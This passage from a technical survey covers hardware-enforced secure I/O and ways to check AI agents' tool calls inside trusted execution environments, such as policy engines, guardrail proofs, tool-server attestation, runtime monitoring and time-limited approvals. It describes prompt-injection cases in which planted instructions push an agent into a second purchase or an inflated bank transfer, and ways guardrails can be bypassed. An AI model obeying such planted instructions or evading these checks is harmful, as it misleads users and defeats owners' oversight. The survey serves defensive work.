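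Another prototype made the host send its own network traffic through the protected card, so that an attacker who disabled the card would also lose their connection. The prototype worked on its own, but von Plata could not include it in the full demonstration because the network enclave could serve only one client at a time. Even a complete version would deter attackers from blocking the card but could not stop them.

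Noori and Shepherd point out that physical memory protection checks accesses by the processor but not direct memory access (DMA) by other devices. A machine with devices that use DMA therefore needs a separate unit to restrict their access to memory.

### Moving the rules outside the processor

In Keystone, the monitor can rewrite the rules at any time. *TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) puts enforcement in separate hardware and prevents the operating system from changing an enclave's connections on its own. The chip consists of tiles, each holding a processor core, an accelerator, memory or an I/O device. A small hardware unit sits between each tile and the rest of the chip, and tiles can communicate only through channels that the operating system's kernel has set up in these units.

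The units enforce two new protections. The first is an exclusive memory region that accepts requests only from the tiles that own it. The second is a lock that prevents the kernel from changing a tile's channels without the consent of the program on that tile. The kernel can propose a change, which freezes the channel until the program accepts it.

The kernel can still reset a tile, for instance if its program crashes. Without further protection, the kernel could then load a different program that could use the old program's channels. Each unit therefore counts its tile's resets, and a channel stops working if the count has changed since the kernel created the channel. Each message also carries the sending tile's number, which software cannot forge, so a driver can refuse commands from the wrong sender.

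Attestation covers these settings as well as the code, so a remote user can check which tiles a driver is connected to. A measurement of the driver's code alone would not show this.

Asmussen and colleagues built a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits researchers can reconfigure. The additions for TEEs make up about 19% of the logic in each hardware unit and 27% of its registers. The cost in speed depends on the task:

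- Setting up a communication channel took less than 4% longer, and messages sent over it afterwards took no longer than before.
- Access to main memory slowed by less than 1.5%, but access to fast memory on another tile slowed by up to 20%.
- Three tests with encryption and hashing accelerators slowed by less than 5%, mostly during setup.
- A database showed no measurable slowdown.

TeeM3's trusted software came to 72,587 processor instructions, compared with 248,308 for the system it is based on. Asmussen and colleagues count almost 3.8 million for Keystone, nearly all in its firmware. That figure is doubtful, because it implies about 126 instructions per line of firmware source code, compared with about two per line for Keystone's monitor. Keystone has 71,825 lines of source code. TeeM3 has up to 112,824, but most of those are in libraries that it uses only in part.

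TeeM3 has less than half as much trusted circuitry as CURE, another RISC-V design that can assign devices to individual enclaves. HECTOR-V, which also controls access to peripherals, has about a quarter as much trusted circuitry as TeeM3 but is less flexible.

Asmussen and colleagues intend TeeM3 for equipment such as industrial robots, cars and medical wearables. They tested it with accelerators, and an application supplied the data a sensor would normally provide, so the results do not yet show how well the design controls a physical device. The kernel can deny service by resetting a tile or freezing its channels.

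### Encrypting a reading beside the sensor

SensorGuard-RV, which Noori and Shepherd published in November 2026, removes the driver software from the path once the sensor is running. It combines a logical path to the sensor with a cryptographic path from there to the processor. The prototype uses an accelerometer, a sensor that measures acceleration, and a small RISC-V processor on an FPGA:

1. Trusted firmware configures the sensor at startup and then hands it to a fixed hardware controller. Only a hardware reset can reverse this.
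2. When software requests a reading, the controller obtains it from the sensor, encrypts it and adds a sequence number and an authentication tag.
3. Ordinary software copies the encrypted packet through memory. It can drop the packet or hold it back but cannot forge one.
4. A new processor instruction checks and decrypts the packet. It releases the reading only if the tag is correct and the sequence number is higher than the last one accepted.

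The handover also blocks the sensor's data line to the ordinary interface, because software could otherwise capture the raw reading while the controller encrypted it. Software can no longer send commands to the sensor either, so it cannot change the sensor's settings. Noori and Shepherd cite ConfuSense, in which researchers injected commands to change the operating modes and sampling rates of drone sensors. The drawback is that legitimate programs also cannot adjust the settings until the next reset.

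SensorGuard-RV uses a random number generator, which Sancus lacked, to prevent replay after a reset. At each handover, the hardware picks a new 96-bit random number and uses it in every nonce, so packets from before the reset no longer decrypt correctly.

The sequence number shows the order of the readings but not their age. The host could hold back a packet and deliver it much later, and the processor would accept it if no newer one had arrived. A delayed soil reading could mislead the farm's controller. Noori and Shepherd leave an age limit to future work.

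A protected reading took 51.9 microseconds to reach the processor. Fetching the data from the sensor took 49 microseconds, and encryption and decryption together took only 0.3. The system handled 5.3% more readings per second than one with an ordinary software driver. Noori and Shepherd suggest that the dedicated controller saves more time than the cryptography adds, but they did not test the two changes separately.

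The hardware overhead was much higher. The processor system needed 2.6 times as much logic, and its estimated power use rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts, which would matter for a battery-powered sensor in a field. The two encryption engines, which protect the reading as it passes through untrusted memory, account for about 95% of the added logic. Exclusive access added little hardware, since the ownership switch, controller and packet registers are tiny by comparison.

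The prototype handles only one sensor, an accelerometer, and only two of its three axes. It does not isolate or attest the program that uses the readings, and that program has to run at the processor's highest privilege level. The prototype protects only inputs and cannot detect someone physically shaking the accelerometer.

### SGX and the missing device

SGX reserves part of the machine's main memory for enclaves. The processor requires every protected enclave address to map to a page in that reserve. A valve's registers are on a device, outside the reserve, so they cannot become enclave memory.

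An enclave can use addresses outside its protected range, but the host controls what they map to. If the enclave writes a "close" command to the valve's address, the host can redirect the write to unused memory and leave the valve open. Enclaves also run with ordinary application privileges, so they cannot handle interrupts themselves. SGX blocks devices from using DMA on enclave memory.

Weiser and Werner's SGXIO works around this by putting a small trusted hypervisor beneath the normal operating system. The hypervisor gives a trusted driver sole access to a device, such as the keyboard or screen. The driver and the application's enclave then exchange encrypted, authenticated messages, which the operating system carries but cannot read or forge. The application has to trust the hypervisor, which SGX normally treats as a possible attacker. SGX attestation does not cover the hypervisor, so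 SGXIO also uses a TPM, a separate security chip, to verify which hypervisor the machine started.

Intel announced on 9 October 2026 that its forthcoming Diamond Rapids server processors would be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will concentrate on TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines, and extend it with trusted I/O and cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission that AMD made the better choice for hosting companies by protecting whole virtual machines from the start.

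The change will take years. Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) still lists SGX alongside TDX for the Xeon 6+, with a launch date of 1 June 2026. Diamond Rapids, which Intel will sell as Xeon 7, is due in 2027, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Xeon 7 Diamond Rapids Now Slated for 2027* (2026). Intel will also support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. But a new system that depends on SGX, including the SGX part of Scopelliti and colleagues' framework, has a limited future on Intel servers. Moving such a system to TDX would add a whole guest operating system to the trusted computing base, but it would also provide a direct route to suitable devices.

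### Admitting a device to a confidential virtual machine

That direct route is for PCIe devices. PCIe is the standard connection for graphics processors, network cards and fast storage in servers. Three standards let a confidential virtual machine admit such a device instead of relying on a bounce buffer:

- SPDM, from the industry group DMTF, lets a device prove its identity, report measurements of its firmware and set up an encrypted session.
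- IDE, a part of the PCIe standard, encrypts and authenticates traffic on the PCIe link and detects replayed or reordered packets.
- TDISP, from PCI-SIG, the group that maintains PCIe, controls how a virtual machine takes over a device or one of its interfaces. A device may offer several interfaces so that several virtual machines can share it.

The host still chooses which device to offer. A trusted component of the processor platform, such as the TDX module on Intel machines, then acts as an intermediary between the virtual machine and the device:

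1. The trusted component opens an SPDM session with the device and collects its certificates and firmware measurements.
2. The trusted component and the device set up keys for the PCIe link.
3. The trusted component asks the device to lock the interface. The device fixes its security settings and returns a nonce.
4. The virtual machine examines the certificates, the measurements and a report on the locked interface, which lists details such as its register ranges. It can reject the device at this point.
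5. If the virtual machine accepts, the trusted component sends a start request that contains the nonce, which ties the approval to the configuration that the device locked.
6. The platform then allows the device to use DMA on the virtual machine's private memory and gives the virtual machine protected access to the device's registers.

If the host changes a locked setting, the interface goes into an error state and stops handling private data. The virtual machine must repeat the process before it can resume. The host can therefore interrupt the connection but should not be able to redirect it unnoticed.

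As with any attestation, the virtual machine needs reference values to compare with the device's measurements. The device must also protect data after receiving it. Schneider and colleagues treat this protection as a separate part of trusted I/O, because an encrypted link is of little use if another customer can read the data inside the device.

This matters especially for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models, because they hold the model, the user's prompt and the answer. A confidential GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and can attest its firmware. NVIDIA's earlier confidential GPUs, starting with the H100, authenticate themselves to the virtual machine's driver and exchange encrypted data with it through bounce buffers. With TDISP, the GPU can use the virtual machine's private memory directly, which avoids the extra copying and software encryption.

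Support was still uneven in late 2026. Intel's implementation is TDX Connect. In 2025, Intel wrote that its Xeon 6 processors supported it, that operating systems and devices would probably not be ready until later that year, and that NVIDIA planned support in its Blackwell GPUs. Intel's 2026 security report advertised TDX Connect as part of "end-to-end protection" for AI workloads. AMD's equivalent is SEV-TIO, and Arm has specified device assignment for its own confidential virtual machines. Besides a processor with the feature, a buyer needs firmware and system software that support TDISP.

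Intel's "end-to-end" also refers to the path between the processor and the accelerator. For an agent that controls a tap, that path covers the model's computation but does not extend to the tap. If the agent's virtual machine admits a network card through TDISP, the host can no longer alter the data between the virtual machine and the card, but the command still has to cross a network to reach a controller in the field. The virtual machine has verified the card but not the controller. A remote actuator therefore needs its own authenticated endpoint, such as a driver module that holds a connection key and has sole control of the tap's valve.

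### The designs compared

The overheads in this table come from different tests on different hardware, so they can't be used to rank the designs. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Design | Kind of path | Hardware needed | Trusted software | Measured cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sancus split driver | Logical to the device, cryptographic between modules | Sancus processor | 838 lines in the smart-home test | 12.35 ms for secure I/O in that test | Old permissions may work again after a reset |
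| TrustZone peripheral assignment | Logical | Arm chip with TrustZone and suitable peripheral controls | Secure-world operating system and device driver | – | Cannot reserve a device for one enclave |
| Keystone with exclusive I/O | Logical | RISC-V chip with physical memory protection | 71,825 lines for Keystone itself | 730 cycles per round trip between enclaves | One device and two enclaves use all eight rules |
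| TeeM3 | Logical | New protection unit on every tile | 72,587 instructions | Under 5% in accelerator tests | No test with a real sensor or actuator |
| SensorGuard-RV | Logical at the sensor, cryptographic to the processor | Sensor controller and a new processor instruction | Setup firmware and the program that uses the reading | 51.9 µs per reading; estimated power up from 118 to 368 mW | One sensor, inputs only |
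| SGXIO | Logical to the device, cryptographic to the enclave | SGX processor and TPM | Hypervisor, driver and application enclave | – | Intel is ending SGX |
| TDISP with a confidential virtual machine | Cryptographic on the link, logical at both ends | Processor and PCIe device that both support it | Guest operating system, platform module and device firmware | – | Protection ends at the PCIe device |

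## Checking an agent's tool calls inside an enclave

A valve's driver module can confirm that a command came from whoever holds its connection key, but not that the command obeys the owner's rules. Suppose the owner allows the valve to open only at night. If the AI agent holds the key, a misleading message can lead it to send an authentic command to open the valve at noon. Access to the key therefore has to go through code that checks each command against the owner's rules and that neither the agent nor the host can change.

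Running an agent in a TEE isn't enough to secure its tool calls. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities (2026)*, a proposal for cryptographically binding agents to their tools, points out that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools. Several recent designs therefore check tool calls separately from the agent. They differ in where the check runs and in whether the service receiving a call can verify the decision or has to trust the sender.

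### Omega's three privilege levels

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* describes Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. Giving each agent its own virtual machine would be simpler, but each one took about 18 seconds to start in the researchers' tests, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server. When agents share a machine, one under an attacker's control could interfere with the policy engine or with other agents, because all the code in a confidential virtual machine runs at the same privilege level by default.

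Omega divides the machine using virtual machine privilege levels, a feature of SEV-SNP. The hardware keeps a table of which levels may access each page of memory, and less privileged code cannot grant itself more access.

- Level 0, the most powerful, holds a small trusted monitor. It sets the memory permissions of the other levels and measures the software that loads after it.
- Level 1 holds the platform, which handles storage, the network and a confidential GPU, and the orchestrator, which starts the agents and contains the policy engine.
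- Level 2 holds the agents and the language model, each in its own memory.

Because agents have no direct network access, they have to call the orchestrator to use a tool or contact another agent. The orchestrator checks each request before the platform sends it.

The policy engine is Open Policy Agent, an existing program that evaluates rules against structured data. Rules written in Omega's own language can specify the servers and functions an agent may use, limit the values it may pass to them, cap the number of calls, or require the user's permission. The engine refuses calls to any tool that no rule allows. The agent's provider writes a policy with blanks, and the user fills them in for the task.

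### A purchase from proposal to log entry

In one of Omega's tests, a user asks an agent to buy a guitar. An attacker has planted an instruction in the agent's context that guitars must always be bought in pairs. The policy for this task amounts to:

$$\text{allow} \iff (\text{server is on the approved list}) \wedge (\text{function is "buy"}) \wedge (\text{number of "buy" calls} \le 1)$$

Under the published design, the request would go through these steps:

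1. The user sends the request, the policy and a nonce over an encrypted connection that ends inside Omega.
2. The agent gives the request and its other context to the language model, which proposes a purchase. The agent passes this to the orchestrator as a tool call.
3. The policy engine extracts the server, function and arguments from the call and evaluates the rule. The first purchase satisfies it, so the platform sends the call to the shop.
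4. The agent follows the planted instruction and proposes a second purchase. This would exceed the limit, so the engine rejects the call and returns an error to the agent.
5. The orchestrator records both calls and both decisions. The platform adds the next value of a trusted counter to each log entry, encrypts the entry and writes it to ordinary storage.
6. Omega returns the result to the user, along with the relevant part of the log and an attestation report.

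The rule limits only the number of calls, so if the shop's function accepts a quantity, the agent could order two guitars in a single call. Omega's language can limit the quantity too, but whoever writes the policy has to think of adding that limit.

In another test, the user asks the agent to send a $125 bank transfer, and a planted instruction tells it to add 1,000 to the amount. A general rule that permits transfers doesn't distinguish the intended amount from the altered one, so Omega's policy requires the user's permission. This protects the user only if they notice the wrong amount. The screen is also outside the enclave, so malicious software on the user's device could show $125 while the agent prepares to send $1,125, which is the same problem as the fake login screen.

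### Attesting only what has changed

Measuring everything that could have affected the purchase takes too long to repeat for every request, so Omega stores the measurements that stay the same and adds only new ones, a method called differential attestation.

| What Omega attests | Average time | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | On the user's first contact |
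| Model | 15.6 s | On first use |
| Agent | 1.6 s | On first use |
| Input and output | About 200 ms | For every request |

When a user first connects, the user and Omega complete the usual attestation exchange and set up an encrypted connection. Omega's report also covers a hash of the GPU's report. After each task, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result. It then puts these measurements in a second report, along with the stored measurements and a new nonce.

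The researchers verified this protocol with Tamarin, a program that can prove security properties of cryptographic protocols. Their model includes an attacker who can read, alter and drop any network message. They proved that if the user's check of the second report succeeds, a genuine Omega instance computed that result for that request with the required model, agent and policy. They also proved that the attacker did not learn the request or the result. The proof assumes that AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry from which it loads agents and models. It covers only the protocol, so a mistake in the orchestrator's code or in a policy could still let a bad purchase through.

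The second report also arrives after the task, when the shop may already have shipped the guitar. It can help the user dispute the purchase but not prevent it. Before the purchase, the user has to rely on the first report and on the policy engine working correctly.

Omega's published interface supplies attestation reports to users but not to the shop, which receives an ordinary tool call and has to trust the sender. An attacker who obtained the agent's shop credentials could order guitars from another computer without involving the policy engine. Preventing this requires that the agent not hold credentials for its tools and that the gateway that checks its calls add them only after approval, as *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) states.

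### What the Omega prototype tested

Omega's prototype ran on real SEV-SNP hardware with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, but without the three privilege levels or the trusted boot process that measures each layer of software. It had a real outer virtual machine but lacked the hardware barrier between the agents and the policy engine, which is central to the design.

The researchers estimated that the barrier would lengthen a task by at most 0.03%, since switching between privilege levels and back takes about 0.01 milliseconds. This low overhead is plausible, but it is not evidence that the barrier would keep a hostile agent out.

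On a set of web tasks, each step took 5% to 20% less time with Omega than with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. It took 7% more on average than with ordinary virtual machines, and 36% more than with containers, which isolate programs but let them share an operating system. These comparisons exclude the time for attestation measurements. Starting an agent took roughly a tenth of a second.

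The researchers also tested the policies against five kinds of attack, using simulated tools and an open-weight model from OpenAI. Without a policy, the attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts. With a policy, none succeeded, as long as the user refused the altered bank transfer. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies meant to stop them, so the test shows that the engine enforces a suitable rule, but not how often a user would have written that rule beforehand.

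The agent did not always complete the user's task when an attack was stopped. The model made the correct tool call in 99% of normal tasks, 71.2% when its context contained a malicious instruction, and 81% when the policy engine was also active. The engine's error messages sometimes helped the model recover. The smallest model tested made the correct call in only 27.3% of tasks with the policy engine, compared with 76% in normal use. In the farm example, such an agent might fail to close the tap during a flood even if it never opened it wrongly.

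Each policy check took 39.8 milliseconds on average, much less than the roughly 1.67 seconds the model took per request. The delay could still matter for a machine that needs a faster response.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Omega protects users from the cloud operator. But someone who chats with an agent online may have more reason to distrust its developer, who can advertise a safety check and never run it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the developer to prove that a particular guardrail ran. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, responses or tool calls. Unlike a policy engine, it may use an AI model.

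The developer puts a public, open-source guardrail in a wrapper program and runs it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. The TEE measures the wrapper, and the developer then loads the agent, whose design can stay secret. Everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through the wrapper. For an input $x$ and a response $r$, the wrapper computes

$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$$

and the TEE signs a document that contains $d$ and the wrapper's measurement. The user checks Amazon's signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and recomputes $d$ from the conversation.

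Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering:

| Change | What revealed it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | Wrong measurement | 10 of 10 |
| One byte of the signed document | Invalid signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Wrong hash | 100 of 100 |

Any sound hash and signature should catch these changes, so the tests show that the software works as intended but are weak evidence of its resistance to a determined attacker. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Signing added about 98 milliseconds, and checking the signature took about 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, around 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the same agent, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

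Jin and colleagues warn against presenting a proof of guardrail as proof of safety, because the guardrail itself can be wrong. In their measurements, Llama Guard 3, which screens for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki, which checks facts, caught 81% of the false statements, but 29% of those it flagged were true. A malicious developer can also test responses against the public guardrail until a harmful one gets through, then present it with a valid proof.

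The measurement does not cover the agent. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only prompts, not executable code. In their experiments, the AI models ran outside the enclave, including the one behind Llama Guard 3. The proof showed that the wrapper used the guardrail service, but the user still had to trust the service's answer. Users also have to trust Amazon, whose hypervisor isolates the enclave.

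Here the user can verify the proof before acting on the response, without asking the developer or an auditor. But a tool the agent uses while preparing the response receives no such proof.

### Separate enclaves on a personal device

On a phone, the companies that supply the agent, the model and the apps may want to keep their code and data from one another and from the phone's operating system. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) runs each component in a separate confidential virtual machine, using Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Each company attests its own virtual machine before sending it any secrets. The virtual machines also attest one another, then communicate through shared memory that the operating system cannot read or change.

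A banking app could therefore check which agent program is at the other end of the connection before accepting a payment request, which Omega's shop cannot do. The app still could not check whether any rule had approved the payment, and AgenTEE has no policy engine for tool calls. The user's instructions are less well protected. They reach the agent through an ordinary app, because Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their own devices. A compromised phone could change the payee before the agent received the request.

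No commercial chip supported CCA when Abdollahi and colleagues published their work in April 2026, so they used OpenCCA, a prototype on a small Radxa board. Queries from the agent to the model took less than 5.15% longer than queries between two ordinary processes. Abdollahi and colleagues did not time calls to apps. The board was very slow, and the median chatbot response took 98 seconds even with the smaller of the two models. The researchers present the figures as an approximation of how future hardware might perform.

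### Certificates for tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A tool server describes its own capabilities to the agent's application, and the protocol has no way to verify this description. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes an extension called AttestMCP to fix this. A recognised authority signs a certificate that lists what each server may do. Every message carries an authentication code, a timestamp and a nonce, and the application rejects a message that is more than 30 seconds old or repeats a nonce. By default, data may pass from one server to another only with the user's permission.

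AttestMCP does not use a TEE, despite its name. The certificate identifies the server but does not include a measurement of its code, so an attacker who took over a certified server could keep using its certificate until the authority revoked it. The checks run in the agent's application, which Maloyan and Namiot assume the attacker cannot modify, but a malicious host could remove them.

In 847 test scenarios, AttestMCP reduced the share of successful attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the application had stored the certificate check. Some of the improvement probably comes from restricting data flows between servers, which Maloyan and Namiot also tested separately:

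| Data flow between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| With the user's permission | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The paper elsewhere gives 8.7% as AttestMCP's result for attacks that spread between servers. That figure matches the result for the outright ban, not the default setting, so a typical user might get weaker protection.

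*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a related product from the author's company, Enclawed. It also verifies a signed document from the server, and it limits the agent to an approved list of tools on each server. For example, if a Gmail server offers an unapproved tool that deletes every message, the agent's software blocks calls to it. As with AttestMCP, the signature comes from a key holder, not a TEE, and the agent's own machine must be trustworthy.

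Forough and colleagues compared seven systems and credited only Omega and AttestMCP with directly protecting tool calls. Omega controls which calls leave the agent's machine, while AttestMCP helps the agent's application verify the server that receives them. Neither gives that server evidence that a policy engine approved the call.

### Detecting violations on a computing cluster

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for agents on shared scientific computing clusters. AEGIS monitors what an agent does and intervenes if it breaks a rule, rather than holding calls back for approval. Software on each machine records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and its network connections. Once a second, the software sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the agent's permitted behaviour. The verifier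 can then have the cluster slow down, suspend or end the agent's job.

Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. Unlike a launch measurement, it covers what the agent does after it starts. But it relies on the operating system kernel, the monitoring software and the cluster scheduler, much of which a TEE is meant to remove from the trusted computing base.

AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, about 500 milliseconds after the violation. By then, 50 to 519 bytes had typically left the machine, which is a tiny part of a scientific dataset but enough for a password. Reporting ten times a second cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds and increased the verifier's processor use from 0.04% to 0.44%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS cannot prevent the first harmful step, which makes it a poor safeguard for irreversible actions such as bank transfers.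 AEGIS also gives no evidence to the service that receives the transfer.

### Keeping a log that reveals changes

Most of these systems log what the agent did, and several link the log entries in a hash chain. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow. With the chain alone, someone who controls the entire log can still recalculate every hash, though signatures help prevent this. That person can also delete the newest entries, which the reader can detect only by knowing from another source how long the log should be.

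The values of Omega's trusted counter show whether the host has restored an old copy of the log. But Omega writes entries in batches to save time, so a host that shut down the virtual machine at the right moment could presumably destroy the latest entries before they reached storage.

Omega's log links each action to the agent's identity, input, context and policy, so it comes close to a full decision trace. Ali and colleagues sign a record of every decision, including refusals. A log of only allowed actions would not show the owner that an agent had tried to open the tap a hundred times before finding a request that the rules permitted. Signing the records raised the median decision time from less than 0.001 milliseconds to about 0.1 milliseconds.

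Even a complete log of this kind records nothing after the command leaves the protected environment. It can show that the policy engine approved an order to close the tap, but not whether the tap closed.

### Hardware tests and software stand-ins

Ali and colleagues published an evaluation in November 2026 that measures what each layer of protection adds. In their full design, a request goes ahead only if it meets four conditions:

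$$\text{Execute} \iff A \wedge P \wedge V \wedge (R \le \tau)$$

$A$ means that the request's credential is valid, $P$ that the request satisfies the fixed policy rules, and $V$ that the attestation report is valid. $R$ is a risk score, and $\tau$ is the highest score the operator accepts.

The layer that stands in for a TEE is ordinary software. It converts the request to a standard format and hashes it within the same process, without memory isolation. Its attestation uses a shared secret key instead of a hardware signature. Ali and colleagues state that this setup does not provide evidence about TEEs.

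The researchers generated 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks. Access control based on the requester's role blocked 67.4% of the attacks. Adding a rule that kept each customer to their own data raised this to 72.3%, and adding the full policy and risk checks raised it to 74.6%, though these checks also refused 4.7% of legitimate requests. Attestation stopped only eight more attacks, bringing the total to 75.3%. That increase depends on how many attacks with altered software the researchers chose to generate, so it doesn't measure how useful attestation would be in practice.

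A more informative follow-up test separated attacks with bad credentials from those with altered software and looked at 92 that passed the policy. Credential checks stopped 61 and attestation checks stopped 58, but stopping all 92 took both, so neither check could replace the other.

They also replayed recorded tool calls from AgentDojo, a set of tests for attacks on agents, through a simpler gateway than the main prototype. It blocked 523 of 588 attacks and left 91 of 97 legitimate tasks unaffected. The test used no live model, so it did not show how an agent would react to a refusal. The main prototype kept no record of used requests and its credentials did not expire, so an attacker could submit an exact copy of an approved request and have it accepted again.

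### What the receiving service can check

The next table compares the evidence that reaches the other end of a call with the conditions under which the researchers tested each system.

| System | What the recipient can check | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | The user can check the result and the log; the tool server trusts the sender | Real TEE and GPU, without the internal privilege levels or trusted boot |
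| Proof-of-Guardrail | The user can check that the guardrail ran | Real TEE, with the AI models outside it |
| AgenTEE | An app can check the agent's code | CCA prototype on a development board |
| AttestMCP | The agent's application checks the server, which gets no proof of approval | Software only |
| AEGIS | The cluster's verifier checks behaviour; outside services get no evidence | Real cluster hardware without a TEE, plus controlled simulations |
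| Ali and colleagues' prototype | The control software checks the request before a tool runs | Artificial and replayed requests, with a software stand-in for the TEE |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) gives the receiving organisation a larger role. When an agent from another organisation sends a request, the recipient first verifies the agent's identity and certificate. It then compares a report of the agent's current model, tools and system prompt with the versions the agent's own organisation approved. The recipient also applies its own rules to every database read and write that follows, so it does not have to rely on the sender's policy decision.

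Nguyen and Husain simulated 14 kinds of attack with five AI models and used other models to judge the results. The full set of checks raised the share of contained attacks from 43% to 84% and added about 174 microseconds to each request. The configuration check raised the share of attempts stopped from 0% to 100% for substituting a different model, and from 27% to 100% for replacing the agent's system prompt.

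In the simulation, the check read the agent's configuration directly because everything ran in one process. Between real organisations, the recipient would have to rely on a report from the sender's machine. A dishonest sender could run one model and report another, and the recipient could not detect this from a signature made by the sender's own software. Hardware attestation could provide independent evidence, but Nguyen and Husain did not test it. Their check also runs only when a request first arrives, so if the receiving agent passes the work to a colleague's agent, nobody checks that agent's configuration.

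## Binding a machine's motion to the approval it received

A policy engine approves requests, but what matters on a work site is the movement that follows. For a valve the two are nearly the same, because "close" is a single value in a register. An order for an excavator to dump a load of soil becomes a path for four joints that takes more than ten seconds to complete, and other software works out that path after the AI agent has made its request. The excavator can therefore make a movement that nobody approved, even though someone approved the request:

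- An attacker or a fault may swap the approved motion for another one.
- The approval may expire, or the operator may revoke it, before the motion starts or while it is under way.
- The machine may have moved since the check, so a path that was safe from its old position now starts somewhere else.

Connection keys and nonces don't prevent this. They show that a command is genuine and new, but the command can still carry the wrong path or rely on an approval that has lapsed.

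### Time of check and time of use

A system that checks a condition and acts on it later can act wrongly if the condition changes in between. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. In the classic example, a program checks that a user may write to a file, and an attacker replaces the file before the program opens it.

With AI agents the gap is often longer, because a language model runs between one step and the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in another paper titled *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 agent tasks with at least two tool calls and judged that 56 could go wrong in this way. For example, an agent might read a calendar and later assume that nobody has changed it. In their tests with Slack tools, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds. Merging the two tool calls into one cut it to 0.07 seconds, which makes an attack harder to time but not impossible.

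Approvals can go out of date too. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied language models that approve changes to self-adjusting computer systems. In five simulated environments, 3.4% to 24.7% of approvals had become wrong after eight simulation steps. Estimating how long each approval would stay valid reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. For digital actions, *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes an approval that works only once and only while the relevant facts stay the same. If someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer permits the payment.

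The longer a decision waits to be carried out, the more likely it is to go out of date. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues analysed a workshop's event log in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). They found that a machine's situation rarely changed within a minute of a decision, unless the decision came just as the machine fell idle. Among decisions that waited an hour, 5% to 43% had gone out of date, depending on how the workshop scheduled its jobs. An agent's proposal could easily wait that long in a queue for a person to confirm it.

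### From an order to a path

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, October 2026) ties approval to the motion itself. The study uses a simulated 30-tonne excavator that takes orders from a language model. Earlier work such as *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) ties a robot's symbolic actions to a signed mission, but a symbolic action such as "dump at the site" does not specify the robot's path.

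The operator issues a mission contract, which lists the permitted destinations, skills and numeric limits, and a capability, which is a permission within that contract. The capability expires after a set time, and the operator can revoke it earlier. The language model then proposes an action, which specifies a skill, a destination, a target and a speed. A motion generator turns the action into angles for the swing, boom, arm and bucket over time, and a certifier checks sampled points on this path against the limits of the joints and hydraulic cylinders. If both the action and the path pass, a program called the gateway authorises the motion, and an executor drives the hydraulics.

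The gateway also checks where each part of the action came from. The skill and destination must come from a trusted command, while observations may supply only the numbers the contract allows. A misleading sign on the site therefore can't change the destination.

In the study's threat model, an attacker controls what the language model reads, the actions it proposes, and the content and timing of requests to start a motion. The attacker can also replay old messages but cannot tamper with the gateway or write directly to the actuators.

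### The lease, term by term

For each approved motion, the gateway issues a lease that allows the executor to start that motion once:

$$L = \mathrm{MAC}_{K_g}\big(n,\ r,\ H(a),\ H(\mathcal{T}),\ H(x_0),\ H(M_v),\ C,\ \mathcal{B}_\rho,\ t_0,\ t_e\big)$$

MAC is an authentication code made with the gateway's secret key $K_g$, so it no longer matches if anyone changes a value in the brackets. $H$ is a hash function.

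| Term | What it represents | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| $n$, $r$ | A nonce and the request's identity | Using the same lease twice |
| $H(a)$ | The approved action | Changing the destination, target or speed |
| $H(\mathcal{T})$ | The exact path that the generator produced | Swapping in another path |
| $H(x_0)$ | The machine's measured state at approval | Presenting the approval with a different recorded state |
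| $H(M_v)$ | The version of the mission contract | Acting under a contract that the operator has since changed |
| $C$ | The operator's capability | Acting outside the permission, or after it ends |
| $\mathcal{B}_\rho$ | The joint positions from which the motion may start | Starting from too far away |
| $t_0$, $t_e$ | The times of issue and expiry | Using an old lease |

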